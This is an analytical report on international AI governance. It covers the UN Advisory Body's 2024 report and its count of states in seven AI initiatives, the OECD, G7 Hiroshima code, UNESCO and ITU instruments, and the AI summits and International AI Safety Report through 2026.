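# The UN AI Advisory Body and Other International AI Governance Initiatives

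## The UN Advisory Body and its survey of existing AI initiatives

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 experts, to recommend international arrangements for governing AI. The Advisory Body finished its work in September 2024 with its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*.

Many AI governance initiatives already existed when the Advisory Body began work. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market democracies, had adopted AI principles in 2019, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The British government opened the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park, within days of the Advisory Body's first meeting. *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint* (Kerry, 2024), a commentary for the Brookings Institution,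 a Washington think tank, cites a Council of Europe tally of some 450 AI governance initiatives. The Advisory Body claimed that the UN, as the one organisation to which nearly every state belongs, could connect these initiatives, and it did not propose to replace any of them. It based much of this claim on a count showing that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had no part in any of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN.

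### Mandate, members and method

Guterres suggested such a body in 2020, in a plan for digital cooperation, and acted on the idea once generative AI became widely used. In *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, a video message for the launch of the final report, he recalled serious concerns that a small group of countries and companies held the power over AI.

The UN Secretary-General chose the members from more than 2,000 nominations. They came from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, and from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. All members served in a personal capacity, so their agreement did not commit their governments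 or employers. They claimed only a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. The final report therefore has the standing of expert advice rather than an agreement negotiated by states.

The terms of reference asked the Advisory Body for two documents. The first, due by the end of 2023, would analyse the options for international governance. The second, due by 31 August 2024, could go as far as recommending in detail the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency for AI. The Advisory Body also had to avoid duplicating existing forums, use existing platforms where it could, and respect the prerogatives of states, regions and industry, so its instructions already leaned towards connecting existing initiatives rather than building new ones.

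The first document, the *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), appeared in December, less than two months after the Advisory Body started work. It set out five guiding principles, including that governance should be inclusive and should rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. It also listed seven functions that international institutions might perform, ordered by institutional "hardness", from horizon scanning and building scientific consensus at the soft end to elaborating norms and securing compliance at the hard end.

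Consultation on this text took up much of the following spring. The members held 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts, on subjects from agriculture to armed conflict, and received over 250 written submissions. They also commissioned a risk survey of 348 AI experts from 68 countries. The final report came out on 19 September 2024, almost three weeks past its deadline. Three days later, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, the agreement in which UN members decided what to create.

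### The gaps and the recommendations

The Advisory Body sorted the failings of existing arrangements into three gaps. One is the representation gap, its term for the exclusion of whole regions from the forums where governments discuss AI rules.

The coordination gap was the lack of any mechanism to keep the various efforts compatible. Outside the UN, nothing connected the plurilateral initiatives (arrangements among a limited group of states), the standards organisations and the scientific assessments. Inside the UN, agencies had acted piecemeal. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) worked mainly with telecommunications ministries, and UNESCO mainly with education and science ministries. The Advisory Body listed 29 documents on AI from the UN and related organisations, none of them binding.

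The implementation gap lay between commitments and results. Accountability was weak, and many countries lacked the skills, computing power and money to act on what they had agreed to. The Advisory Body estimated that capacity-building would require $350 million to $1 billion a year. The digital transformation stream of the UN's Joint SDG Fund, which finances development projects, had funded only one project, for $250,000.

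Seven recommendations followed:

1. An international scientific panel on AI, to publish an annual survey of capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties.
2. A policy dialogue on AI governance, meeting twice a year alongside existing UN gatherings.
3. An AI standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and standards and to identify missing ones.
4. A capacity development network of UN-affiliated centres offering training, computing power and data.
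5. A global fund for AI, with public and private contributions, for countries that cannot otherwise obtain those resources.
6. A global AI data framework, with common principles for training data and model agreements for sharing it.
7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, to support the other six.

The Advisory Body intended the panel and the dialogue to improve representation and coordination, and the network and the fund to improve coordination and implementation. Guterres backed all seven recommendations.

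### Counting membership in seven initiatives

The evidence for the representation gap is the count. The Advisory Body took seven instruments from outside the UN that reached across regions:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019);
- the AI principles of the G20, a forum of large economies (2019);
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, or GPAI, a group of governments and experts that grew out of the G7 (2022);
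- the group that drafted the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation (2022–2024);
- the Bletchley Declaration (November 2023);
- the G7 ministers' statement on the Hiroshima Process, the G7's project on advanced AI (December 2023);
- the ministerial statement of the Seoul summit (May 2024).

A country counted as a party if it had itself endorsed the text or, for the Council of Europe, joined the drafting. Membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough.

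Canada took part in all seven initiatives: it endorsed both sets of 2019 principles, the GPAI declaration, the G7 statement and the texts from Bletchley and Seoul, and it helped draft the Council of Europe's convention. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul statement six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand did the reverse. The full distribution was as follows.

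| Initiatives joined, out of seven | Number of countries |
|---|---|
| 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 0 | 118 |

The top row consists of the G7 countries: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the 118 absent countries, 48 are in the UN's African group, which has 54 members, and 44 are in the Asia-Pacific group, which also has 54. Latin America and the Caribbean accounts for 25 of the absent countries, out of 33 states in the region, and Eastern Europe for one out of 23. None of the 29 members of the Western European and other states group is absent.

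The Advisory Body also found uneven membership among the 60 countries that ranked highest in an index of AI capacity, so size and poverty do not fully explain the disparity. According to the Advisory Body, the uneven membership also affected agendas. The main initiatives rarely discussed subjects that mattered more to some of the excluded regions, such as access to computing power, the governance of training data and AI in armed conflict.

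### How much the count proves

Part of this pattern results from which initiatives were sampled. One was a G7 ministers' statement that only G7 members could endorse, so it was nearly true by definition that exactly seven states belonged to all seven initiatives. The finding that 118 countries belonged to none is more informative, because several of the other initiatives were open to more countries.

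The Advisory Body conceded that the seven initiatives "are not always directly comparable". Some grew out of standing organisations with fixed memberships, while for others a host government chose whom to invite. Joining two years of treaty drafting earns the same point as endorsing a summit declaration, so the scores measure participation and are a poor guide to influence.

Every Western state and all but one of the Eastern European states had already joined at least one initiative in their own right. Without the rule on regional unions, EU membership would therefore have raised some middling scores but barely changed the total of 118 countries that had joined none. The exclusions affect Africa more, because the count left out regional initiatives, and so the AI strategy that African Union ministers endorsed in 2024 did not add to any African country's score. The sample also omits China's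 own governance initiative, launched in 2023.

Kerry objected that the count overlooked indirect participation. He was writing about a draft that leaked in July 2024 and already contained the 7 and 118 figures. The G7 invites leaders from the African Union and elsewhere to its summits, and he listed 19 countries of the Global South that took part in the OECD, GPAI, the Bletchley summit or the group of countries supporting the Hiroshima Process. His point is fair but does not overturn the finding. The Advisory Body had already counted 24 states from Africa, the Asia-Pacific and Latin America that had joined at least one initiative. Kerry's list is about as long and still leaves out well over a hundred countries.

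A larger qualification is that the Advisory Body left out the UN's own instruments, namely UNESCO's recommendation and the two General Assembly resolutions on AI of 2024. The Assembly adopted the first of those resolutions without dissent, so including it would have left almost no countries in the bottom row. The omission is defensible, because the survey's purpose was to test whether anything outside the UN was global. But it means that the 118 countries had not been shut out of international discussion of AI altogether, since the survey showed only that they were absent from non-UN initiatives. This distinction is easy to miss in the UN's press release for the launch, *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), which gives the two figures without stating that they cover only non-UN initiatives.

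The sample also stops in May 2024, and the Advisory Body expected its survey to be out of date within months.

Whether countries' absence from AI initiatives does harm is still disputed. Kerry thought it sensible for the G7 to lead, since its members had the most advanced AI and small like-minded groups move faster than 193 governments with different interests. He saw what the Advisory Body considered a patchwork as "polycentric governance", the economist Elinor Ostrom's term for many centres of decision working in parallel, where one can fail without bringing down the rest. The Advisory Body granted that selectivity was understandable at an early stage, but argued that small groups defeat some of their own aims because they can neither make rules compatible worldwide nor prevent a race to the bottom among countries that never joined. This argument seems right for safety rules that a developer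 could escape by moving abroad, but it is weaker for principles and definitions, which other states can copy without having helped to write them.

### "Glue" and "enabling connector"

The Advisory Body proposed a modest institutional remedy. It described the proposed AI office as the "glue" between its other proposals, and in a diagram of the whole field it labelled the UN an "enabling connector", linked to the OECD, GPAI, the G7, the G20, the Council of Europe, the AI summits, standards organisations and regional bodies.

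The Advisory Body spoke of identifying where the UN could lead, where it could help others coordinate and "where it should step aside". Its individual recommendations would have linked the UN's work to existing initiatives. The scientific panel would build on research by the OECD and GPAI and on the scientific report that the British government had commissioned after Bletchley. The policy dialogue would give a "stable home" to discussions that otherwise moved from one summit host to the next. The UN would write no standards of its own. ITU and the main non-UN standards bodies could jointly lead a first standards summit, and a standards exchange would act as a clearing house for what they and others had produced. GPAI's two centres of expertise could join the capacity network, and the AI office could work with the OECD on a collection of national laws and policies.

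The proposals depended on voluntary cooperation because they would not have obliged the G7 or the OECD to share work, align definitions or attend meetings. The office could have offered them only its convening power and the UN's near-universal membership.

Critics objected to the design for opposing reasons. Kerry accepted an AI office that would align the UN's agencies and reach out to others, but he thought the draft created a "superstructure" over work already under way elsewhere. He cited the standards exchange, which would evaluate other bodies' standards as well as list them. He wanted the UN to focus on expanding access to AI and the skills to use it.

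Global Partners Digital (GPD), a human rights organisation that had supported the members' work, thought the plan did too little. GPD's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) contrasted the plan with the interim report, whose premise was that form should follow function, meaning that institutions should be designed after deciding which functions governance requires. GPD thought the final report instead filled gaps in existing arrangements and paid less attention to harmonising norms around human rights, where the UN had most to contribute. GPD also feared that gathering the new processes in one office, probably in New York, would give civil society fewer opportunities to participate than the UN's scattered forums had.

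### Why no agency

The Advisory Body declined to recommend an agency with powers of its own instead of a connector, although its terms of reference had invited a plan for such an agency and some respondents to the interim report wanted a body with "muscle and teeth". It did so because its consultations had produced no convincing case for an institution that would monitor, verify and enforce, which would first require treaty obligations, and because member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation.

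The Advisory Body also doubted the most popular model, the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under that model, states receive help with peaceful nuclear technology and in return accept safeguards against its use in weapons. This works because nuclear programmes need specific materials, are expensive and are hard to hide. The Advisory Body expected AI-based weapons to be inexpensive and easy to hide, and it noted that companies as well as states control the most powerful AI systems.

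The refusal was provisional. The Advisory Body named three developments that might justify starting a formal process:

- the prospect of AI systems that no one can control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that no one can trace back to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which it judged absent from the systems of 2024.

An agency created in response might set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify compliance and coordinate emergency measures. The Advisory Body recognised that waiting for such signs could mean acting too late. It suggested that, in the meantime, the scientific panel could commission research on the thresholds and governments could use the policy dialogue to report serious incidents. However, it offered no test for deciding when a threshold had been crossed, and it left the decision to act with the same member states whose reluctance had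 helped to rule out an agency.

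## The OECD, the G7, UNESCO and the ITU: principles, codes and standards

The Advisory Body chose not to propose an agency, so it depended on organisations that already worked on AI. Four of them, the OECD, the G7, UNESCO and the ITU, had produced many of the principles, codes and standards that the UN would have to connect. All of these texts are voluntary, and they differ mainly in whom they address and how they are followed up.

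| Organisation | Main instrument | Addressed to | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Governments that adhere, and everyone who develops or operates AI | Periodic report to the OECD Council |
| G7 | Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | Developers of advanced AI | Companies' own reports, which the OECD publishes |
| UNESCO | Recommendation on AI ethics (2021) | UNESCO's member states | National reports and readiness assessments |
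| ITU | Technical standards | Companies and governments that choose to use them | Voluntary adoption |

### The OECD's principles and its offers to the UN

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness and safety; and accountability. Five more recommendations cover government policy, from research funding to international cooperation. Governments that adhere to the Recommendation make a political commitment to do their best to implement it.

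The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system to make clear that it covers generative AI. An AI system is now, roughly, a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can affect the physical or virtual world. In May 2024 the OECD addressed disinformation and misuse, and added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that behaves in undesired ways.

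The OECD proposed terms for working with the UN before the Advisory Body finished its work. In its March 2024 response to the interim report, the OECD (2024) credited the UN with expertise in capacity-building and human rights law, and described its own main role as expert analysis and the exchange of good practice. It offered to extend its database of national AI policies, which then covered 70 jurisdictions, to the remaining UN members. It also suggested that a UN official join its expert group on AI futures and that the two organisations jointly develop the next version of its AI incidents monitor.

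In the same response, the OECD pointed to GlobalPolicy.ai, a platform through which it already met every few months with the UN, UNESCO, the World Bank, the Council of Europe and three other bodies. The Advisory Body therefore slightly overstated the lack of coordination among initiatives. But members mostly used the platform to share information, and neither the G7 nor the standards organisations belonged to it.

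The Advisory Body wanted its scientific panel and AI office to work with the OECD, and the UN and OECD reached an agreement within days of the final report. Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, met in New York in September 2024. The OECD (2024) announced that the two organisations would collaborate on regular, evidence-based assessments of AI's risks and opportunities. The announcement included no timetable, budget or description of a joint publication.

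The OECD's page on its contributions to UN work on AI lists two written submissions but no joint assessment. It also lists four OECD resources, including the incidents monitor and the online policy observatory, that the UN Scientific Panel cited in its preliminary report of July 2026. The panel is a 40-member expert body that the General Assembly created later. It therefore drew on OECD research, as the Advisory Body had hoped, but citing another organisation's data requires much less cooperation than assessing risks together.

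The second of the two submissions was for the Global Dialogue, the UN's new forum on AI governance. The OECD sent it in April 2026 and published it in June, shortly before the forum first met. In it, the OECD (2026) offered:

- definitions of an AI system and an AI incident, and a common format for reporting incidents;
- recent analysis of AI agents and of open models;
- a catalogue of more than 1,000 tools for making AI trustworthy;
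- its policy database, which had grown to more than 2,200 initiatives from some 88 jurisdictions and organisations, still fewer than half the number of UN members.

The OECD wanted the Global Dialogue to bring this material to a wider audience and avoid duplicating it. The EU took a similar position, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges UN AI dialogue to unite global rules, avoid system clashes*. This position is cooperative but gives the UN a narrow role. Governments outside the OECD would learn to use existing definitions, and the OECD did not suggest that they might help rewrite them.

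### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7 addressed its code of conduct to companies. It launched the Hiroshima Process under Japan's presidency in 2023 and published the code that October, listing eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The actions include testing for risks before and after release, publishing systems' capabilities and limits, protecting models against theft and helping users to recognise AI-generated content. The code sets no penalties for organisations that don't follow it.

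According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), G7 members asked the OECD to develop a mechanism for monitoring voluntary use of the code. The OECD ran a pilot, then opened the reporting framework in February 2025. Organisations describe how they manage risks under a common set of headings, and the OECD publishes their reports so that readers can compare them.

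The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, but sources disagree about how many organisations wrote them. The OECD gave the number as nine in its submission to the Global Dialogue, while *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the non-profit Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), counts 25 organisations that had published reports by 4 May 2026. CAIDP's figure fits better with a scheme in which each organisation reports on its own practices. Still, 25 is few for a framework that had been open to developers worldwide for 15 months. The OECD also told the Global Dialogue that reporting had improved coordination inside companies and helped them with clients and investors, but this evidence came from the participants.

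On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a shorter version 2.0, designed to attract small and medium-sized firms. It accepts reports from organisations that deploy or supply advanced AI as well as those that develop it. This should increase the number of reports, but a small firm that uses another company's model can disclose little about how the developer handles the most serious risks. The OECD has since begun to analyse the new reports, first in *Inside AI risk management* and then in *Governing agentic AI*, which covers systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision.

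Support from G7 leaders was less evident. They met at Évian, in France, less than three weeks after the launch and adopted nine declarations. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) observed in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that none of the leaders' texts referred to the Hiroshima Process. The leaders' discussions of AI covered child safety, supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. Reporting can continue without a yearly endorsement because the OECD runs it. However, the G7 governments are well placed to press large developers to take part, and they missed an obvious opportunity to do so at Évian.

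The Advisory Body did not name the Hiroshima Process among the research partners for its scientific panel. The process has since been connected to the UN mainly through the OECD, which recommended that the Global Dialogue build on the reporting framework.

### Can small groups open up fast enough?

Supporters of small groups argue that countries with similar values can agree quickly and admit others later. They are right about speed. The OECD adopted its principles a year after deciding to form an expert group on them, and the G7 finished its code within months of launching the Hiroshima Process.

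All three arrangements are also open to more countries. Countries outside the OECD can adhere to its principles. In May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group for countries that support the Hiroshima Process, and 49 countries and regions joined, according to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. France and Canada announced GPAI in 2019, and it started work in 2020 and merged its activities with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. The OECD (2024) announcement of the merger invited developing and emerging economies to join and promised all members equal footing. India and Senegal, for instance, have the same formal standing in GPAI as OECD members.

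The Advisory Body acknowledged this openness in a footnote to its final report. But it said that openness might not bring representation and legitimacy "at the speed and breadth required", because AI was spreading quickly while a few countries and companies still made most of the decisions.

GPAI's membership since then supports the Advisory Body's position. The partnership grew from 44 countries at the time of the merger to 46, plus the EU, two years later, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Only eight of the 46 are outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Senegal is the only African member, and China is not a member. The Friends Group has done little to broaden participation, since most of its initial supporters were also OECD members.

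GPAI's entry conditions help explain its slow growth. A country must adhere to the OECD principles, show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate qualified experts and pay €20,000 a year. The fee is small for most governments, but the requirement for experts is hardest to meet in the countries that most need help with AI. Existing members then decide by consensus, which allows any of them to block an applicant for political reasons.

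These groups have more influence than their membership suggests. According to the OECD, many national and regional frameworks already reflect its definition of an AI system, and a government can adopt that definition without joining any of these groups. Small groups can therefore make rules more compatible without adding members, but they have done much less to give other countries a say in those rules.

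### UNESCO's near-universal recommendation

UNESCO had a wider membership than the OECD or the G7. Its then 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation calls on governments to assess the ethical impact of AI systems, not to use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and not to hand life-and-death decisions to machines. It also contains policy chapters on subjects such as education, culture, gender and the environment.

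The Advisory Body left the recommendation out of its count because it was a UN text. It treated the recommendation and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024 as the only exceptions to its finding that no AI initiative could be truly global.

UNESCO's broad membership did not include the United States when the recommendation was adopted, because the country had left at the end of 2018. It rejoined in July 2023, three months before the Advisory Body first met. In July 2025 the US government announced that it would withdraw again, with effect from 31 December 2026. The recommendation will still apply to the remaining members, but the country with many of the leading AI developers will have no seat in the organisation that oversees it. The United States still belongs to the OECD, the G7 and GPAI, which have fewer members than UNESCO.

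UNESCO's main tool for putting the recommendation into practice is its Readiness Assessment Methodology. A government answers questions about its laws, institutions, skills, economy and infrastructure, and UNESCO helps it turn the answers into a list of priorities. Chile was the first country to complete an assessment. By 2025 UNESCO counted around 70 countries that had started or finished one, wider participation than GPAI has achieved. But starting an assessment commits a government to little, and identifying gaps does not supply the missing skills or computing power. The Advisory Body suggested that countries use these assessments to identify gaps, which its proposed capacity network would help fill.

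The OECD has built a similar tool, the AI Policy Toolkit, to help governments measure how closely their policies match the OECD principles. It developed the toolkit through workshops with countries in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America. The two tools could complement each other if governments used UNESCO's assessments to identify needs and the OECD's examples to find policies. Without coordination, a small ministry may have to answer two overlapping sets of questions based on two sets of principles.

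### The ITU and AI for Good

The ITU writes technical standards for telecommunications and related technologies. In 2017 it began AI for Good, a series of summits in Geneva on using AI for health, education and other development goals. The summits now also cover AI governance.

In July 2025 the summit, whose participants represented about 170 countries, included an AI Governance Dialogue, which the ITU organised with 53 UN entities. The dialogue's co-chairs, from the United Arab Emirates and France, summarised the discussions in ten points in the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025). They called for practical implementation, transparency, capacity-building, compatible national policies and attention to AI's energy and water use, among other things. Their most specific point was that governance should cover computing power and large foundation models,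 the general-purpose systems on which developers build other products.

The statement is the co-chairs' own summary, so it does not commit any government. It appeared a month before the General Assembly set the terms of the Global Dialogue and does not mention that forum. Several of its themes, including capacity-building, transparency and compatible rules, are also in the Global Dialogue's mandate, but by then most international discussions of AI included them.

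In July 2026, the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. According to Tanner and colleagues, its roughly 44 members include heads of state and government, heads of UN agencies and senior figures from companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. James Manyika of Google, who had co-chaired the Advisory Body, is also a member. The commission follows the model of the Broadband Commission, an earlier joint project of the ITU and UNESCO, and its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

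Its members give the commission direct access to companies that could pay for connectivity and computing power. It is much less suited to writing rules, because most UN member states have no seat and several of the companies sell the infrastructure it is likely to recommend.

### What became of the standards exchange

The Advisory Body proposed an AI standards exchange because the number of AI standards was growing without agreed definitions of basic terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". Two products could therefore both meet a fairness standard while passing different tests. By the Advisory Body's count, four global standards bodies, the ITU, ISO, IEC and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), together had 117 AI standards by June 2024, up from three in 2018.

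In the Global Digital Compact, UN members called on standards bodies to work together on AI but did not create the exchange. This was close to the OECD's advice in March 2024 that existing standards organisations should keep a central role in an industry-led system.

The ITU, ISO and IEC carried out part of the proposal themselves. In 2025 they opened an online database called the AI Standards Exchange, and that December they held a joint AI standards summit in Seoul. The database provides the register the Advisory Body had wanted, at least for finding standards. The Advisory Body had also wanted its exchange to evaluate standards, but no comparable institution does this. Kerry had objected to that part of the plan, and standards organisations had little reason to invite outsiders to evaluate their work.

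The ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* reports that participants in ITU discussions wanted AI standards to be mainly technical and based on consensus, while taking account of frameworks such as the OECD principles and the Council of Europe's convention. They also saw a need to define how AI agents interact.

The standards with the most immediate legal importance come from European standards bodies, which in 2026 approved the first in a series intended to support the EU's binding AI Act. Different groups are also developing methods for testing AI models in parallel. At the 2026 AI for Good summit, one workshop built on the ITU's work on benchmarks, while a Chinese research academy launched its own international initiative to pool evaluation resources. Listing all this work in a register will not make the results comparable.

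### Overlapping mandates inside the UN

The ITU and UNESCO are specialised agencies, each with its own founding treaty, budget and assembly of member states, so the Secretary-General cannot direct either. AI falls within both mandates. It also attracts donors, corporate partners and ministers, so each agency has a reason to present AI governance as a matter for its own expertise, which is standards and connectivity for the ITU and ethics for UNESCO.

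The UN system's Chief Executives Board surveyed 57 UN entities in February 2024, and the 44 that replied reported 50 documents on AI governance.

The public record shows overlap more clearly than open conflict. The ITU held its AI Governance Dialogue while governments were still negotiating the Global Dialogue, and UNESCO has its own global forum on AI ethics. In 2026 the ITU launched its commission four days before the Global Dialogue opened. The Global Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society then all took place in Geneva in the same week. This saved delegations travel, but small ones could not follow everything at once.

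The ITU and UNESCO also cooperate, jointly leading the UN's inter-agency working group on AI. The Advisory Body suggested a division of labour in which the ITU would cover standards, UNESCO ethics and governance capacity, and the UN human rights office accountability. These boundaries are hard to keep in practice. A standard for measuring bias in a hiring system, for example, requires a technical test, a view of what counts as fair and some knowledge of discrimination law, so all three bodies could reasonably claim it. The Advisory Body expected its proposed AI office to promote a coherent approach, but the office would have had no authority over the agencies. For the Global Dialogue, the UN chose a joint secretariat, which divides the work but does not settle who leads on AI.

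## The AI summits and the International AI Safety Report

The AI summits have no fixed membership, unlike the OECD, the G7, UNESCO and the ITU. Each host government decides whom to invite and what to discuss, and no permanent secretariat checks what participants do about their declaration. The Advisory Body criticised the summits' changing attendance and offered the UN as a complement to them. The summits led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the science of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task.

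### Four summits and a changing agenda

| Summit | Text | Endorsers | Notable countries missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Mexico, New Zealand |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU | Brazil, China, Ireland |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations | United Kingdom, United States |
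| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 86 countries and two organisations at first | No major AI power |

The British government called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, and the declaration dealt mainly with safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the declaration's argument that the most capable AI systems carry particular risks, including misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks. The declaration also acknowledged AI's wider effects on human rights, fairness and privacy.

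In Seoul, ministers named innovation and inclusivity alongside safety in the title of their statement. The most practical result was a promise by sixteen companies to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks from their models. At least some followed through, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of these practices remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law.

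France named its meeting the AI Action Summit. According to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*, the Paris statement called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical and sustainable as well as safe. The United States refused to sign, and Vice President JD Vance argued that regulation could "kill a transformative industry". He also warned against partnerships with "authoritarian" regimes, which Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* described as a jibe at China, which did sign. The British government also refused because it thought the text offered too little practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

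People who had wanted more attention to safety were disappointed too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Straits Times reported that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it had turned from risk to "commercial opportunities". The newspaper mainly blamed American pressure but also noted President Emmanuel Macron's eagerness to promote French companies. Other governments were moving in the same direction. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* described the EU as backing away from its strictest proposals, and Lawfare described a similar shift from safety to prosperity in the G7's messages.

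India was the first developing country to host a summit. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists the declaration's seven themes, which include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills and "secure and trusted AI". Safety, the main subject at Bletchley, was now one of the seven. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration contains no concrete commitments. Governments pointed to voluntary, industry-led measures on security and listed several optional initiatives, including one to pool research capacity across countries. Fortune (2026) reports that many had hoped the summit would help middle powers keep AI's benefits from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies, but that some of them left with mixed feelings after a week that produced more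 investment than binding commitments.

An agenda centred on development can also address safety. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 Safety Report that AI safety in the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and the readiness of institutions. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, made a related point at a summit session recorded in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Singapore builds no aircraft, she said, but it could not run a busy airport without considering how others build and maintain them. By the same reasoning, countries that only buy AI have good reason to join discussions of its safety.

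Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Swiss officials previewed their preparations in July 2026 at a meeting described in the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Some participants proposed holding hundreds of community assemblies on AI and feeding the results into the summit and the next Global Dialogue.

### A "stable home" for a "fluid process"

The Advisory Body finished its work between the Seoul and Paris summits. In its final report, it credited the summits with helping 20 to 30 countries align on AI safety but objected that participation had been inconsistent, citing five countries that had endorsed only one of the first two texts. Since 25 countries endorsed both, the inconsistency was numerically modest. It mattered mainly because one of the five was China, which has many of the leading AI developers outside the United States.

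The Advisory Body presented its proposed policy dialogue as a "stable home" to complement the "fluid process" of summits. The dialogue's agenda would be steadier because one of its two annual meetings could focus on opportunities and the other on risks. This argument has since grown stronger, because the summits moved from risk towards opportunity as hosts and leading governments changed their priorities, and a fixed pair of meetings would have kept a place for both.

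The argument about attendance looks weaker after New Delhi. The declaration's 86 initial endorsers outnumbered the 75 countries that had joined at least one of the seven initiatives in the Advisory Body's count. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined soon afterwards, according to Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026). The United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign the Paris statement, endorsed the declaration, as did China and Russia. The summits had therefore reached many more countries without moving to the UN, although more than half of the UN's members had still not endorsed the declaration.

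The declaration probably won such broad support because it required so little. The Paris statement was not binding either, so the United States may have changed its position more because the New Delhi text explicitly favours innovation and industry's own measures. A UN forum would also struggle to secure stronger commitments, because even more governments would have to agree. But it could offer continuity, since governments would meet on a known schedule and could ask one another what had become of earlier promises.

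Two of the summits' most durable results, the company frameworks and the Safety Report, came from Bletchley and Seoul, where fewer than 30 countries endorsed the texts. That supports Kerry's view that small groups can act faster, and suggests that the number of endorsers is a poor measure of what a summit achieves.

### How experts write the Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The British government commissioned it, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired every edition. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute and also has staff at Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

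For the 2026 edition, more than 30 writers drafted the chapters from existing research, and outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. The writers sent a combined draft to an advisory panel, senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The writers then decided which comments to accept. More than 100 experts contributed in all.

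Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the Safety Report's advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. By contrast, the member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, one of the Advisory Body's models for a UN panel, approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. The Safety Report's independence makes it faster to produce and harder for any government to weaken. But a government can nominate a panel member without accepting the findings, so the "backing" of 29 countries is fairly weak support.

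The panel's membership has been more stable than attendance at the early summits. The 30 countries that nominated members for the first two editions were exactly those that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement or both. Brazil, China, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand have had a nominee for every edition.

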